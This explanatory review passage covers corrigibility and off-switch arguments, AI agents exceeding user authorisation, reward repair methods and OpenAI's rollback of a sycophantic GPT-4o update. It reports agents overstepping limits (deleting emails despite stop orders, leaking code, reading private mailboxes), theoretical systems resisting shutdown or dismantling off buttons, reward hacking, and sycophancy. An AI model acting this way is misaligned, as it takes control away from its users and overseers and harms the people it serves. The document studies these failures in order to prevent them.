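Suppose the assistant's model does not include dinners, so it gives the bad case a probability of zero. It now values the swap at 10. If the traveller never makes a mistake, it also values waiting at 10 and has no reason to prefer either. If she misjudges one proposal in a hundred, it values waiting at 9.9 and makes the swap at once, although the true values are 4 for acting and 8.86 for waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that a robot that is certain of the human's preferences finds it best to wait only if the human is perfectly rational.

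*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that learns a person's preferences from her orders. Each time she orders an action, the robot estimates her preferences from all her orders so far, then takes the action that best fits that estimate. If she sometimes orders the wrong thing, a robot with a correct model can do better than one that always obeys, because it averages out her mistakes. It also obeys less as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are right. Milli and colleagues consider this a reason to want some disobedience in the long run, but only if the model is correct.

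Suppose a flight assistant considers only price and duration. It finds a five-hour flight for $100, a six-hour flight for $200 and a seven-hour flight for $300. The traveller orders the second because it lands near her sister's house. No weighting of price and duration ranks that flight first, so the assistant treats her order as a mistake and books one of the others. In simulations where the human cared about ten features, robots whose models lacked some of them obeyed too little and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more and still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to risk including too many features rather than too few.

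The paper also proposes a trial period in which the robot obeys its first ten orders. For each order, the robot checks whether a model fitted to that order alone would have led to the same action. If the model has the right features and the robot uses the estimate that makes the order most probable, the action should nearly always match the order. If they often differ, the robot keeps obeying permanently. In the simulations, this helped robots whose models had missing features and did not harm the others.

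*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a fault that the trial period would not reveal. For example, an email assistant's software might record archiving and deleting as one action, "remove". During the trial, the user orders it to archive messages, and the assistant predicts "remove" correctly every time. It passes the trial, but when it starts to act on its own, it deletes messages instead of archiving them.

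Carey's main example is a sign error. An action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe alternative is always worth 1. One time in ten, a programming slip turns the −50 into 54. The faulty system then scores the action at 2 or 54, both higher than 1, so it goes ahead whatever the human tells it about which case applies, even if she orders it to shut down. It may have learned everything it could from her, but it misjudges what to do with that information. The action loses 50 in 5 per cent of cases, which lowers the average result by 2.5, more than the other 95 per cent of cases could make up.

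The usual fixes for this aren't reliable. Carey shows that a hard-coded rule to obey shutdown orders works only until the system finds a way to bypass the point where the button takes effect. If the designer gives the system a large reward for shutting down, it shuts itself down even when nothing is wrong. If the reward matches what the system would have received by carrying on, it has no strong reason to prefer either option, so a trivial gain from using the button's parts for something else is enough to make it dismantle the button.

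The theorems in the earlier papers still hold, but only for a system whose model is right. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) sums up the dispute as whether the behaviour is a feature, as Milli and colleagues see it, or a bug, as Carey does. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a system which learns preferences will accept shutdown under four conditions, including that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the system knows everything she has observed. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, though few real assistants would know everything their users have observed. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives an impossibility result for systems that simply maximise expected reward, in a setting where the proxy reward is higher for some catastrophes than for shutting down.

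Carey concludes that an off switch should be a small separate module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even when the rest of the system is wrong. The OpenClaw incident of February 2026 supports this design. Summer Yue's orders to stop deleting her emails reached the agent as messages, which its software had to interpret and follow. She then had to kill its processes, which worked without the agent having to interpret anything. The incident doesn't show that OpenClaw weighed her orders against a model of her wishes, but someone in her position needs a switch that works whatever the cause of the failure.

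### Finding out first and acting later

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects more broadly that uncertainty about people's preferences gives a very capable system no lasting reason to defer to them. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument and includes an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind the off-switch game.

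Suppose a system has two theories left about what people want, and they are equally likely. If it picks one and acts on it, it has an even chance of being right, so acting is worth 0.5. If it instead lets someone switch it off, people will pursue what they want by themselves, which the system values at, say, 0.7. Shutting down is therefore better than guessing. But the system could also stay on, find out which theory is true and then act, which is better still, at nearly 1.

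If a system settles on a correct theory of what people want, they have little reason to object. Yudkowsky worries about a system that is wrong about the substance and uncertain only about the details. In his article's example, the system is sure that people want a universe full of paperclips but doesn't know which colour they prefer. It asks them, gets an answer, and has no further use for them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had also recognized this problem. In their game, the robot learns only from the human's decision, and they warned that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needed and then decide.

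Russell replies that the example assumes a badly chosen prior. The system could become certain about paperclips only if its designer had given every other goal a probability of zero. He also points out that staying on to observe is itself an action, so the system should propose it and wait, as with any other action, unless it is guaranteed to be harmless. If errors in the final model meant that people got only 99.9 per cent of the achievable value, they would probably still be far better off than by their own efforts.

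Yudkowsky answers that the system will stop listening to users once it expects no more useful evidence from them, even if it is still uncertain about what they want. He argues that because the system can foresee that point, it has a reason to resist shutdown now. He also expects that any learning rule people currently know how to write would settle on something far from what they value.

Russell and Yudkowsky also disagree about how much a learning rule achieves. Russell compares it to an algorithm for square roots, which is progress even though it doesn't state the answer to any particular problem. Yudkowsky grants that such a rule helps with building a system that gets people's values right. But he argues that the system wouldn't need an off switch if the rule were perfect, and wouldn't let anybody use the switch if the rule were flawed.

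The main question, according to Astral Codex Ten, is whether a system could end up with a wrong model that nothing can correct. Armstrong and Mindermann's result supports Yudkowsky's argument because it means that watching people for longer may not correct a wrong model. The result doesn't show that the error would be nearly as large as the one about paperclips. Yudkowsky's argument also assumes a system that can foresee its own learning and resist being switched off, so it has little bearing on an email assistant.

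A mild version does apply to ordinary assistants. The flight assistant can read the traveller's calendar instead of asking her about dinners. If that cuts the chance of a bad swap from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the gain from waiting falls from 5 to 0.5, which may be too little to justify interrupting her. If the chance fell to zero, the assistant would have no reason to wait under the off-switch argument.

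### When the guess is right

Many people would object to an assistant that changed their flight without asking, even if the new flight suited them. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) begins with a harmless version of the OpenClaw incident. Emily asks her agent which emails she could archive or delete. It gives her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a few messages. She checks and finds that they were all unimportant, but the researchers write that "something has gone wrong" all the same.

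Comparing an AI agent with a human one helps explain why it should wait for permission before going beyond its assignment. In American agency law, an agent acts on someone's behalf and subject to that person's control, and its most basic duty is to stay within the scope of the assignment. An AI agent that goes further weakens the user's control and her trust in the agent, even if the result is good. It may also leave her responsible for something she didn't decide, which matters most at work. These reasons apply even when the agent is certain about what she wants.

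Christiano's proposal for "act-based" agents, in Arbital's *Act based agents*, offers a partial answer by changing which preferences the system tries to satisfy. An act-based agent aims at what its user wants it to do right now, whereas most of the systems in the off-switch debate aim at what people want in the long run. Christiano illustrates the range of possible preferences with a chess program whose user may care about the next move, the fate of a bishop, the result of the game, how the result affects her research team's reputation, and her life as a whole. An act-based agent tries to satisfy preferences near the narrow end of that range.

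This approach has the advantage of tolerating error, because a system needs only a vague understanding of people to guess that they don't want it to deceive them or take away their control. Christiano compares the right interpretation of someone's preferences to the bottom of a crater. A system that starts anywhere inside the crater will ask that person what to do and won't manipulate them, which brings it closer to the right interpretation over time. Yudkowsky's paperclip system is outside the crater, so he and Christiano disagree partly about how wide the crater is.

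Christiano acknowledges that such a system has only as much foresight as its user. If she can't understand how an action helps her, the system doesn't take it. He thinks this is less limiting than it sounds, because she can take days over a decision that the system makes in seconds, use other AI tools to check it, or hand it to someone she trusts.

The agent still has to predict whether the user would approve. An act-based agent that is 99 per cent sure Emily would approve of a deletion could go ahead without asking, unless it has also learned that she wants to decide for herself.

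Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong target for alignment. People form preferences from their reasons and values, often while choosing, and those preferences change with time and setting. Some values are also hard to trade off on a single scale. They therefore consider learning a reward function suitable only for narrow tasks where people are willing to make such trade-offs. A general assistant, they argue, should instead meet the standards of its role, the "normative ideal of an assistant", and everyone the system affects should help agree on those standards.

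On this view, the need for permission doesn't depend on predicting whether the user would agree. A good bookkeeper waits for her client's instruction before moving his money, even when she is confident he would approve. Waiting is part of being a bookkeeper, even if he has never formed a preference about it. Tan and colleagues say their wide-ranging paper doesn't offer a decisive argument for any single claim. It also leaves the standards to negotiation, so developers can't yet use it to determine which actions need a request.

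A good reply in favour of preferences is that a rich enough model would include the wish to be asked. Suppose the assistant is certain that the new flight suits the traveller. The swap is worth 10, and asking first takes off 1 for the interruption. If her dislike of being bypassed takes off 3, swapping without asking is worth 7 and asking first is worth 9. Maximising expected utility is therefore enough to make the assistant ask, even though it will learn nothing from the answer.

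The two views lead to different actions when the assistant can't ask. Suppose the fare expires in ten minutes and the user is asleep. Doing nothing is worth 0 and swapping is worth 7, so an assistant that follows the preference model buys the ticket, while one that follows the bookkeeper's rule lets the fare expire. Defenders of preferences will say that she would want the ticket, and for a small sum they may well be right. But an assistant using their model would also buy it if the 3 were badly wrong.

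That 3 is hard to learn because users complain only about the actions they notice, and Emily might never have noticed a few missing promotions. An assistant that learned from complaints would conclude that she didn't mind. It also needs a rule for its first week, before it has learned anything about how she feels. A sensible default is to treat an action as forbidden until the user has allowed it, and to let her relax the rule where she finds it tiresome. Defenders of either view could accept this default, for different reasons.

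### How often agents overstep

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, AuthorizationBench, to measure how well agents keep to what users have allowed. They collected 44 real cases of agents overstepping, from news reports, forums and research papers, and turned them into tasks for agents in a simulated environment. They then varied the setting, the stakes and the source of pressure on the agent, which brought the total to 286 tasks. For each task, they wrote down the user's instruction, what would count as finishing it, and which actions would go beyond it.

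The environment doesn't block any of those actions, because it tests whether an agent refrains from something it is able to do. Every task can also be completed by permitted means. In one task, the agent has to fix a programming error and may consult an online forum. During one run, it posted the user's sensitive code on the forum from her account, then reported the correct fix.

The experiment covered four recent models at low and high reasoning effort in three harnesses, for a total of 24 combinations and 6,864 runs. Agents overstepped in 19.2 per cent of runs. The lowest rate for any combination was 10.5 per cent, with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the highest was 26.6 per cent, with GLM 5.3. Rates also varied by harness, with GPT-5.6 Sol overstepping in about 14 per cent of runs in two harnesses and 18.9 per cent in the third.

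| Condition | Share of runs in which the agent overstepped |
|---|---|
| Low reasoning effort | 19.3% |
| High reasoning effort | 19.1% |
| Overstepping would do direct harm | 17.9% |
| Overstepping would do no direct harm | 20.8% |
| Malicious instructions planted in the task | 17.6% |
| Ordinary pressures only | 23.5% |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing | 14.0% |
| Agent did not consult the user before finishing | 21.6% |

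More reasoning made almost no difference overall to how often agents overstepped. Across 91 pairs of tasks that differed only in the stakes, the difference in overstepping wasn't statistically significant. An agent that weighed harm against benefit should have overstepped much less often when its action would leak private data or lose money. Ordinary pressures, such as a permitted route that takes more steps than a shortcut, led to more overstepping than planted instructions did, so defences against attackers won't solve the problem. Completing a task doesn't show that the agent stayed within its permissions, since 19.1 per cent of completed runs included an unauthorised action.

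Agents that consulted the user overstepped less often than agents that didn't. This difference remained after adjustment for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area, but asking may not have caused it, since agents may ask more readily in tasks where the boundary is easier to see. Even if asking caused the whole difference, making every agent ask would lower the overall rate of overstepping only from 19.2 to 14.0 per cent, which is still about one run in seven. Presumably some agents asked about one thing and overstepped on another.

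The user in these tests was another language model with a script. It answered only when the agent contacted it, refused anything out of scope and never volunteered where the limits were. The benchmark counts only violations listed in advance, so the true rate in these tasks could be higher. The limits can also be unclear, even to careful readers. In one task, a performer asked an AI agent to send her show dates to a booking agent, and the AI agent sent the venue, city and ticket tier as well. A human reviewer counted that as overstepping, while the AI judge classed it as useful context, though the two agreed on 97 of 100 runs.

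Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report much higher rates in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*. They tested 13 models on 648 tasks in seven fields. The six models that completed more than 90 per cent of the tasks overstepped in 43 to 61 per cent of runs. In one example, a user asks for a draft of a follow-up email and supplies the contact details. The agent also looks through private customer records and searches a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

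The tasks probably explain most of the gap between the two benchmarks. Cao and colleagues gave every task a permitted route that takes some effort and at least five openings for unauthorised actions, each with a realistic detail that makes the action seem a natural next step. They ran each task eight times with two trial models, and their automatic check accepted it only if at least two runs overstepped. AuthorizationBench also started from cases where agents had overstepped, but Zhang and colleagues kept tasks without requiring new agents to repeat the mistake. The studies also tested different models and defined overstepping differently, since Cao and colleagues count breaches of unstated professional norms. They call their benchmark a stress test, not an estimate of how often agents overstep in ordinary use.

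Agents in the stress test did not usually need to overstep to finish the work. For 86 per cent of the tasks analysed, at least one run succeeded without breaking any limit, although a human check of 20 tasks found the permitted route feasible in only 70 per cent of them. Weak models sometimes had low rates of overstepping because they did little and so had few chances to overstep. Llama 4 Maverick overstepped in 2.9 per cent of runs, but it completed only 27 per cent of its tasks.

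The most common violation was looking at data outside the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so at least once in 54 per cent of tasks, and went beyond the requested objective in 16 per cent. Many products ask for confirmation before the agent sends, buys or deletes something, but that wouldn't stop an agent from reading a manager's mailbox.

### The price of asking every time

Making agents ask before every step is a simple safeguard, but it works only if the user reads the requests. In the off-switch calculation, waiting was worth 9 to the traveller because she read each proposal and blocked the bad ones. If she approves everything without reading it, the bad swaps go through and waiting is worth 4, the same as letting the agent act alone, less the inconvenience of being interrupted. She also appears to have authorised the mistake.

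People who get too many approval requests are likely to stop reading them, which is often called approval fatigue. Suppose an assistant takes 100 actions a day, five of which would do serious harm. Its user reads the first 20 requests carefully and approves the rest unread. If the assistant asks about all 100 in random order, she catches one of the five on average. If it asks only about the 20 riskiest, and four of the five are among them, she catches four and avoids 80 interruptions.

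An assistant that decides for itself when to ask permission has to know which actions are risky, and it will rate a harmful action as safe if its model leaves out the harm. It is therefore better for the designer to decide which types of action need permission than to rely on the assistant's confidence. Deletions, payments, messages sent in the user's name and access to other people's files could always need the user's approval, while archiving a newsletter might not.

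The benchmarks can't measure how many permission requests a person will read, because their simulated users never get tired. Zhang and colleagues list confirmation fatigue among the things they didn't test, and call for studies with real people before anyone concludes that asking caused the lower rate. The agent consulted the user in anywhere from 8.3 per cent of their runs with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 45.6 per cent with Claude Sonnet 5. Real users might find either rate annoying for some tasks and too low for others.

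A user can also give one permission that covers many actions, such as "archive anything from a shop, but never delete it". She then gets fewer requests for approval, and the assistant doesn't have to guess the limit. But permissions go out of date. One of the pressures in AuthorizationBench is an old instruction that still seems to apply although the circumstances have changed. Someone who told her assistant in November to accept every delivery slot it was offered may be away in January, so a permission like that should have an end date.

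## How can a system be repaired when it has misread what people want?

A repair is a lasting correction to a system's preference model, reward or policy, made after the system has behaved in an unwanted way. Most misreadings persist until somebody notices them and changes the system, unlike a permission with an end date, which lapses on its own. A repair affects only what the system does next, so repairing OpenClaw would not have brought back Summer Yue's emails.

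Repairs differ in how many people and situations they affect, and in how easily someone can undo them.

| What changes | Example | How far the change reaches | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stored profile or rule | "Archive shop newsletters" gains the words "except furniture" | One user, wherever the rule applies | Edit the text |
| The reward | Losing a discount code counts for more | Every policy trained on it from then on, but none already in use | Restore the old reward and retrain |
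| The trained policy | The developer trains the assistant further on corrected examples | Everyone who uses the model, possibly in unrelated tasks too | Go back to a saved copy, which loses later improvements |
| A released product | The company withdraws a version | All its users | Release that version again |

A repair achieves little if it targets the wrong part of the system. The ten models that Yoon and colleagues tested could recall every stored preference and still put jokes in formal letters, so correcting the profile would not have helped. A developer can test for this kind of fault by giving the assistant a profile known to be right. If the assistant still goes wrong, the fault is in how it uses the profile. OpenClaw's own repair was to save Yue's instruction as a permanent rule. That would help if the agent had lost track of the instruction, but not if it had read the instruction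 and gone ahead anyway.

### Correcting a written rule

Written rules are easy to change, so if an assistant rewrites them after every complaint, one careless answer can replace a rule that had worked for months. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes CLIPR, a method that applies several checks before a complaint can lead to a new rule.

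CLIPR first asks the user about her preferences, and a language model then turns her answers into a short numbered list of rules. Even this step can introduce errors. In a published example, a user says to avoid caffeine after 2 p.m., but the resulting rule says to avoid it "after lunch". For someone who eats at noon, that rule would start two hours too early.

The assistant then makes decisions under these rules, and the user accepts or rejects each one. Repair works as follows.

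1. CLIPR compares the share of correct decisions in the latest batch with the average so far. It goes further only if the share has dropped by more than a set amount, which was 1.5 standard deviations in most of the experiments, or if there is too little history to compare. If past batches averaged 80 per cent with a standard deviation of 6 points, the trigger is anything below 71 per cent.
2. A "critic", which is a language model with its own instructions, sees only the overall score and decides whether to examine the individual failures. Some drops come from the assistant's own slips and not from its rules.
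3. If the critic finds a likely gap in the rules, it asks the user a question.
4. The critic decides whether her answer calls for a new rule, and drafts one if so.
5. CLIPR applies the revised rules to the decisions made since the last change, and keeps them only if they get at least as many right as the old rules did.

In this way, "always prioritize healthy options" might become a rule that drinks should be both healthy and cold.

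Hyk and Saisubramanian tested CLIPR on three sets of household tasks in which several actions would satisfy the request but only one suited the user. The table shows how often each method chose that action, averaged over four language models.

| Method | Kitchen requests | Tidying objects | Fetching objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPR | 83.3% | 47.8% | 67.1% |
| CIPHER, which learns from corrections (better of two versions) | 72.8% | 44.4% | 57.7% |
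| GATE, which asks questions and keeps the transcript | 64.0% | 33.8% | 60.3% |
| No information about the user | 50.3% | 28.0% | 30.8% |

CLIPR's lead in tidying is small compared with the variation in its own accuracy there, which was about 15 points between models. CLIPR used up to 96 per cent fewer language model calls than CIPHER.

These scores reflect both the quality of the first rules and the quality of the repairs. Two further tests measure repair more directly. In one, CLIPR started with rules that were the opposite of what the user wanted, and its feedback loop significantly improved accuracy on all three sets of tasks. In the other, a simulated user gave misleading answers to the critic's questions, and the final check rejected 25 of the 33 revisions that followed. Compared with accepting every revision, the check raised accuracy by 6.0 points on kitchen tasks, 1.8 on tidying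 and 11.1 on fetching.

Hyk and Saisubramanian also ran a study with 30 people aged 18 to 30. CLIPR chose correctly 84.0 per cent of the time on kitchen tasks like those its questions had covered, compared with 69.5 per cent for GATE and 61.4 per cent for CIPHER. On less familiar tasks, its lead over GATE was only two points, 87.3 to 85.3. All but one participant agreed that the rules described their preferences accurately.

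CLIPR assumes that the user's preferences stay the same, and its final check can block a good repair when they change. Suppose the email assistant has correctly archived 20 furniture catalogues since its last rule change. The user then moves house and objects when it archives the next five. A rule that keeps furniture catalogues would have been right about 5 of the 25, while the old rule was right about 20, so CLIPR would reject the new one. She would have to complain about 15 more before the two rules were right equally often. Checking new rules only against recent decisions would shorten the wait, but it would also make a careless answer more likely to pass the check.

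The first check has a weakness too. It looks for a sudden drop in accuracy, so an assistant that has always been right half the time may never trigger it. CLIPR also needs a verdict on every decision. In the experiments, those verdicts came from an answer key, but real users comment only on what they notice.

### Correcting a reward

A reward is harder to repair than a rule because bad behaviour doesn't show which number caused it. Designers usually work by trial and error, training a system, watching it, editing the reward and training again. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Human Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automate this with a method called Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR). It keeps the designer's original reward and learns something to add to it:

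repaired reward = original reward + correction

Any reward can be written as another reward plus a correction, so the formula alone adds no assumptions. The method saves effort if the correction is simpler than the whole reward, for example when the original is wrong about only a few steps.

PBRR repairs a reward function by learning a correction to it, using a neural network whose output starts at zero. It trains a policy on the current reward, then runs both that policy and a reference policy, such as an older system or one that imitates a few human demonstrations. A person sees pairs of runs, one from each policy, and says which is better. PBRR fits the correction to all the answers so far, trains a new policy on the repaired reward, and repeats.

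To fit the correction, it minimises a loss with three terms:

loss = misfit to the person's choices
+ λ₁ × average squared correction to both runs, where the original reward agreed with her choice
+ λ₂ × average squared correction to the run she preferred, where the original reward disagreed

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, which is small when the repaired reward predicts her choices well. The second discourages changes where the original reward already ranked the runs correctly. The third penalizes raising the score of the run she preferred, but not lowering the score of the other. The weights on the last two terms, λ₁ and λ₂, shrink as evidence accumulates, so enough comparisons can override those terms.

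Suppose a designer scores four ways of handling a shop newsletter, and only the score of 5 for deleting it is wrong. The reference policy leaves everything in the inbox.

| Action | Value to the user | Original score | Repaired by lowering | Repaired by raising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| File in an offers folder | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Leave in the inbox | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6.5 |
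| Archive | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The assistant deletes a newsletter, and the user says she would rather it had stayed in the inbox. To give that answer a probability of 82 per cent, the repaired reward must score leaving 1.5 points above deleting, so the gap has to move by 4.5 points. Both repairs in the table achieve this, and the first term of the loss is the same for both, but they lead to different behaviour. If the repair lowers the score for deleting, the assistant's best option is to move newsletters to the offers folder, which the user likes most, although nobody has asked her about it. If the repair raises the score for leaving, the assistant leaves everything in the inbox. This is the same behaviour as the reference policy, so further comparisons would teach the assistant nothing.

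The third term determines which of the two repairs is chosen. It adds 20.25 (4.5²) times its weight for raising the score and nothing for lowering it. Favoring the lower score makes sense if the original reward is mostly right or too generous, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect hand-written rewards to be. Designers often fail to see how small bonuses add up. In one racing game, an agent circled through checkpoints to collect points and never finished the race.

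PBRR can also stop too soon. Suppose archiving had been worth 3 to the user and the designer had scored it 4.5. After the first repair, the assistant would archive newsletters. The user prefers that to a full inbox, and the original scores rank the two the same way. The second term would therefore keep those scores as they are, and the assistant would never try the folder.

### Watering tomatoes

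Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues illustrate the method in more detail with a small simulated garden, adapted from one that Leike and colleagues introduced in 2017. A robot has 100 steps to water all the tomatoes by visiting them. The original reward function also rewards it for standing on a sprinkler square, from which the tomatoes look watered although they aren't. A robot trained on this reward function goes to the sprinkler and stays there.

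The reference policy waters only three of the tomatoes. A person who compares the two will nearly always prefer it, so PBRR cuts the reward for the sprinkler. The other tomatoes keep their original value, so the next policy can still earn reward by visiting them. In a test without the second and third terms of the loss, PBRR instead raised the reward for the steps the reference policy took. The robot learned to visit the same three tomatoes and didn't explore the right-hand side of the garden.

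The other three tasks came from more realistic simulators.

| Task | Fault in the original reward | Resulting behaviour | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato garden | Pays for tomatoes that only look watered | Stays at the sprinkler | 361 |
| Motorway traffic | Counts average speed, not journey time | Self-driving cars block a slip road so that nobody can join | 361 |
| Insulin dosing | Counts the cost of treatment, not the health risk | Saves money at the patient's expense | 1,521 |
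| Pandemic rules | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict lockdowns when few people are infected | 6,241 |

After two rounds, PBRR did better than every other method in three of the four tasks, and in the traffic task it matched a method that learned a reward from scratch. By the end, it matched or beat the other methods in every task and did much better than the reference policy in all of them. One of the other methods kept the original reward and penalised the policy for straying from the reference policy, much like the KL penalties described earlier. It worked less well because the reference policies weren't good enough to stay close to.

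The main results averaged three runs with different random seeds, which is very few given that the competing methods were unstable. The researchers have since added six more seeds, with fewer rounds in every task except the garden. Across all nine seeds, PBRR was significantly better than each competing method at some stage in every task except traffic, and no competing method was significantly better than PBRR at any point after the comparisons began.

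PBRR needs few comparisons only in relative terms. Two rounds of the pandemic task require 12,482 comparisons, which would take a person about 208 hours at a minute each. The pairs in each round come from only 158 separate runs, so rating each run once might be quicker. The labels came from the true reward with some random error added, not from people. In the garden task, the method coped with slightly noisier labels but did worse when the noise doubled, which is like a labeller's accuracy on a clear case falling from 90 to 75 per cent.

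The mathematical guarantees offer limited reassurance. One theorem shows that total regret (the value lost while the method is still learning) grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so a hundred times as many rounds would cut the average loss per round to about a tenth. But the proof covers a version of PBRR that switches to other pairs of policies when a comparison with the reference policy would reveal too little. That step was too hard to compute in the four main tasks, so the researchers left it out. They tested the full version only on three tiny problems with six states each.

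A second theorem does cover the tested version. It guarantees that, with unlimited error-free comparisons, the policy will be at least as good as the reference policy once it stops changing. This guarantee means little if the reference policy is poor. But PBRR worked about as well with a random reference policy, so its success seems to depend more on seeing contrasting behaviour than on having a good example.

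A repaired reward can also fail when a later system is trained on it for longer. In the insulin task, new policies trained on the repaired reward did well at first but got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. In the pandemic task, longer training improved the results. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise using the same amount of training as during the repair, which limits how developers can use the reward later.

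### Adding to the old reward or starting again

At about the same time, *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) introduced a simpler method for robots that also adds a learned correction to an existing reward. The starting reward can be a designer's formula, code written by GPT-5, or a reward learned from demonstrations. The method fits the correction with the ordinary preference loss, comparing only runs from the robot's own attempts.

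In eight simulated tasks, such as opening a door or making a four-legged robot walk, this approach led to faster learning than PEBBLE, a method that learns a reward from scratch, with all three kinds of starting reward. Keeping the old reward intact also mattered. When the researchers took a reward learned from demonstrations and trained it further on preferences, a robot arm's success at pressing a button stalled at 20 per cent. Success reached 100 per cent when they left that reward alone and added a correction, probably because switching a neural network from one training goal to another damages what it has already learned. Cao and colleagues also report faster learning on a physical robot arm.

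Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared this method with their own, and in the tomato garden it did poorly even after many comparisons. The robot headed for the sprinkler every time. People would prefer the attempts that happened to water more tomatoes on the way, so the method raised the reward for the tomatoes along that route. This gave the robot even less reason to go anywhere else, and it never discovered the top half of the garden.

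The difference probably depends on how the starting reward is wrong. A formula that rewards a robot arm for approaching a door handle is incomplete, but a robot that follows it makes progress and produces useful attempts to compare. The sprinkler reward leads the robot away from the task, so correcting it requires comparisons with some other behaviour. The size of the correction may also matter. Cao and colleagues rescale the starting reward to a standard deviation of 1, then limit the correction to between −1 and 1 per step. A step that the starting reward overrates by five standard deviations would therefore still be overrated by four. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept a similar cap when they tested the method.

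Learning a reward from scratch avoids the old reward's faults but can create new ones. In the garden, one method learned the whole reward from 1,800 preference comparisons. Runs with more tomato visits were always better in those comparisons, so the method learned to reward simply standing on a tomato square, and the robot it trained stayed on one. Learning from scratch is still the better choice when the original reward carries no useful information. When the researchers gave PBRR a random neural network as its starting reward, it never came close to solving the garden task.

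### How OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o

Developers of commercial chatbots face the same difficulties with many reward signals at once. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged them to act on impulse.

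The update combined several intended improvements, including better use of memory, fresher data and an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and a flattering one 0.7, while signals based on what users like give the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If these other signals have a combined weight of w and the primary signal has the rest, then

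honest answer = 1.0 − 0.5w

flattering answer = 0.7 + 0.2w

If a team tests three new signals separately, each with a weight of 0.15, the honest answer beats the flattering one every time, by about 0.93 to 0.73. With all three in place, their combined weight, w, is 0.45 and the flattering answer wins by 0.79 to 0.78, because it wins once w is above about 0.43.

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. So did an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned with its tone and style. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

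The A/B test was a weak safeguard because it relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal. If people give a thumbs up to answers that flatter them, a model trained on those ratings will do well in a test that counts such ratings. In its first account on 29 April, quoted in a thread on its community forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully allowed for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

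OpenAI reversed the update in two stages. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. A rollback is a good emergency measure because the developer already knows how the old version behaves. But it removes whatever was good in the update, and it leaves in place the faulty mix of reward signals, which could cause the same problem in the next round of training.

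The more lasting repair was to the release process. OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy, let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B results were good, and sometimes offer new versions to volunteers first. The May account gives no figures for how much more sycophantic the update was or how much the new prompt helped, so outsiders can't judge from it how well either stage worked.

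### Checking that a repair worked

Repeating the situation in which the system went wrong shows whether the repair handles that case, but the repair may not extend to similar ones, so those need testing too. If the email assistant now keeps the furniture catalogue its user complained about losing, it should also keep one from a shop the user has never mentioned.

A developer also has to check behaviour that nobody complained about, because a correction can change more than it was meant to. In the tomato garden, when the method was learning a reward from scratch, the robot's performance repeatedly fell after new comparisons and recovered after others, because small changes in the reward can produce large changes in behaviour. A developer who stopped after a bad update would have collected more feedback and ended up with a worse system. These falls were visible in the experiment because the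 true reward was known, but nobody has it in ordinary use.

A repair can also replace one fault with another that the developer isn't checking for. After Williams and colleagues filtered its training data, their booking assistant stopped lying but did more to talk users out of their trips. A test that counted only false claims would have missed this. Judging a repair by evidence that wasn't used to make it is therefore safer. For a chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings, that could mean asking people a week later whether its advice had helped.

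CLIPR's final check is a simple way to catch revisions that damage other decisions, but it can miss damage outside the decisions it covers. A revision that spoils one decision in twenty and improves nothing has about a 60 per cent chance of spoiling none of the last ten, and so of passing. The check also goes back only to the last rule change, so a later revision can undo an earlier repair and still pass. Retesting a permanent list of past mistakes after every change would prevent this, provided somebody removed the cases in which the user has since changed her mind.

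A repaired reward should also work when a new policy is trained on it from scratch. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues retrained policies with new random seeds because earlier research had found that learned rewards can fail this test. Their repaired rewards passed it in the traffic, insulin and pandemic tasks. They found the decline in the insulin task when they then trained for longer than before. A developer who expects to use a repaired reward with a more capable system could also run this longer training before releasing anything.

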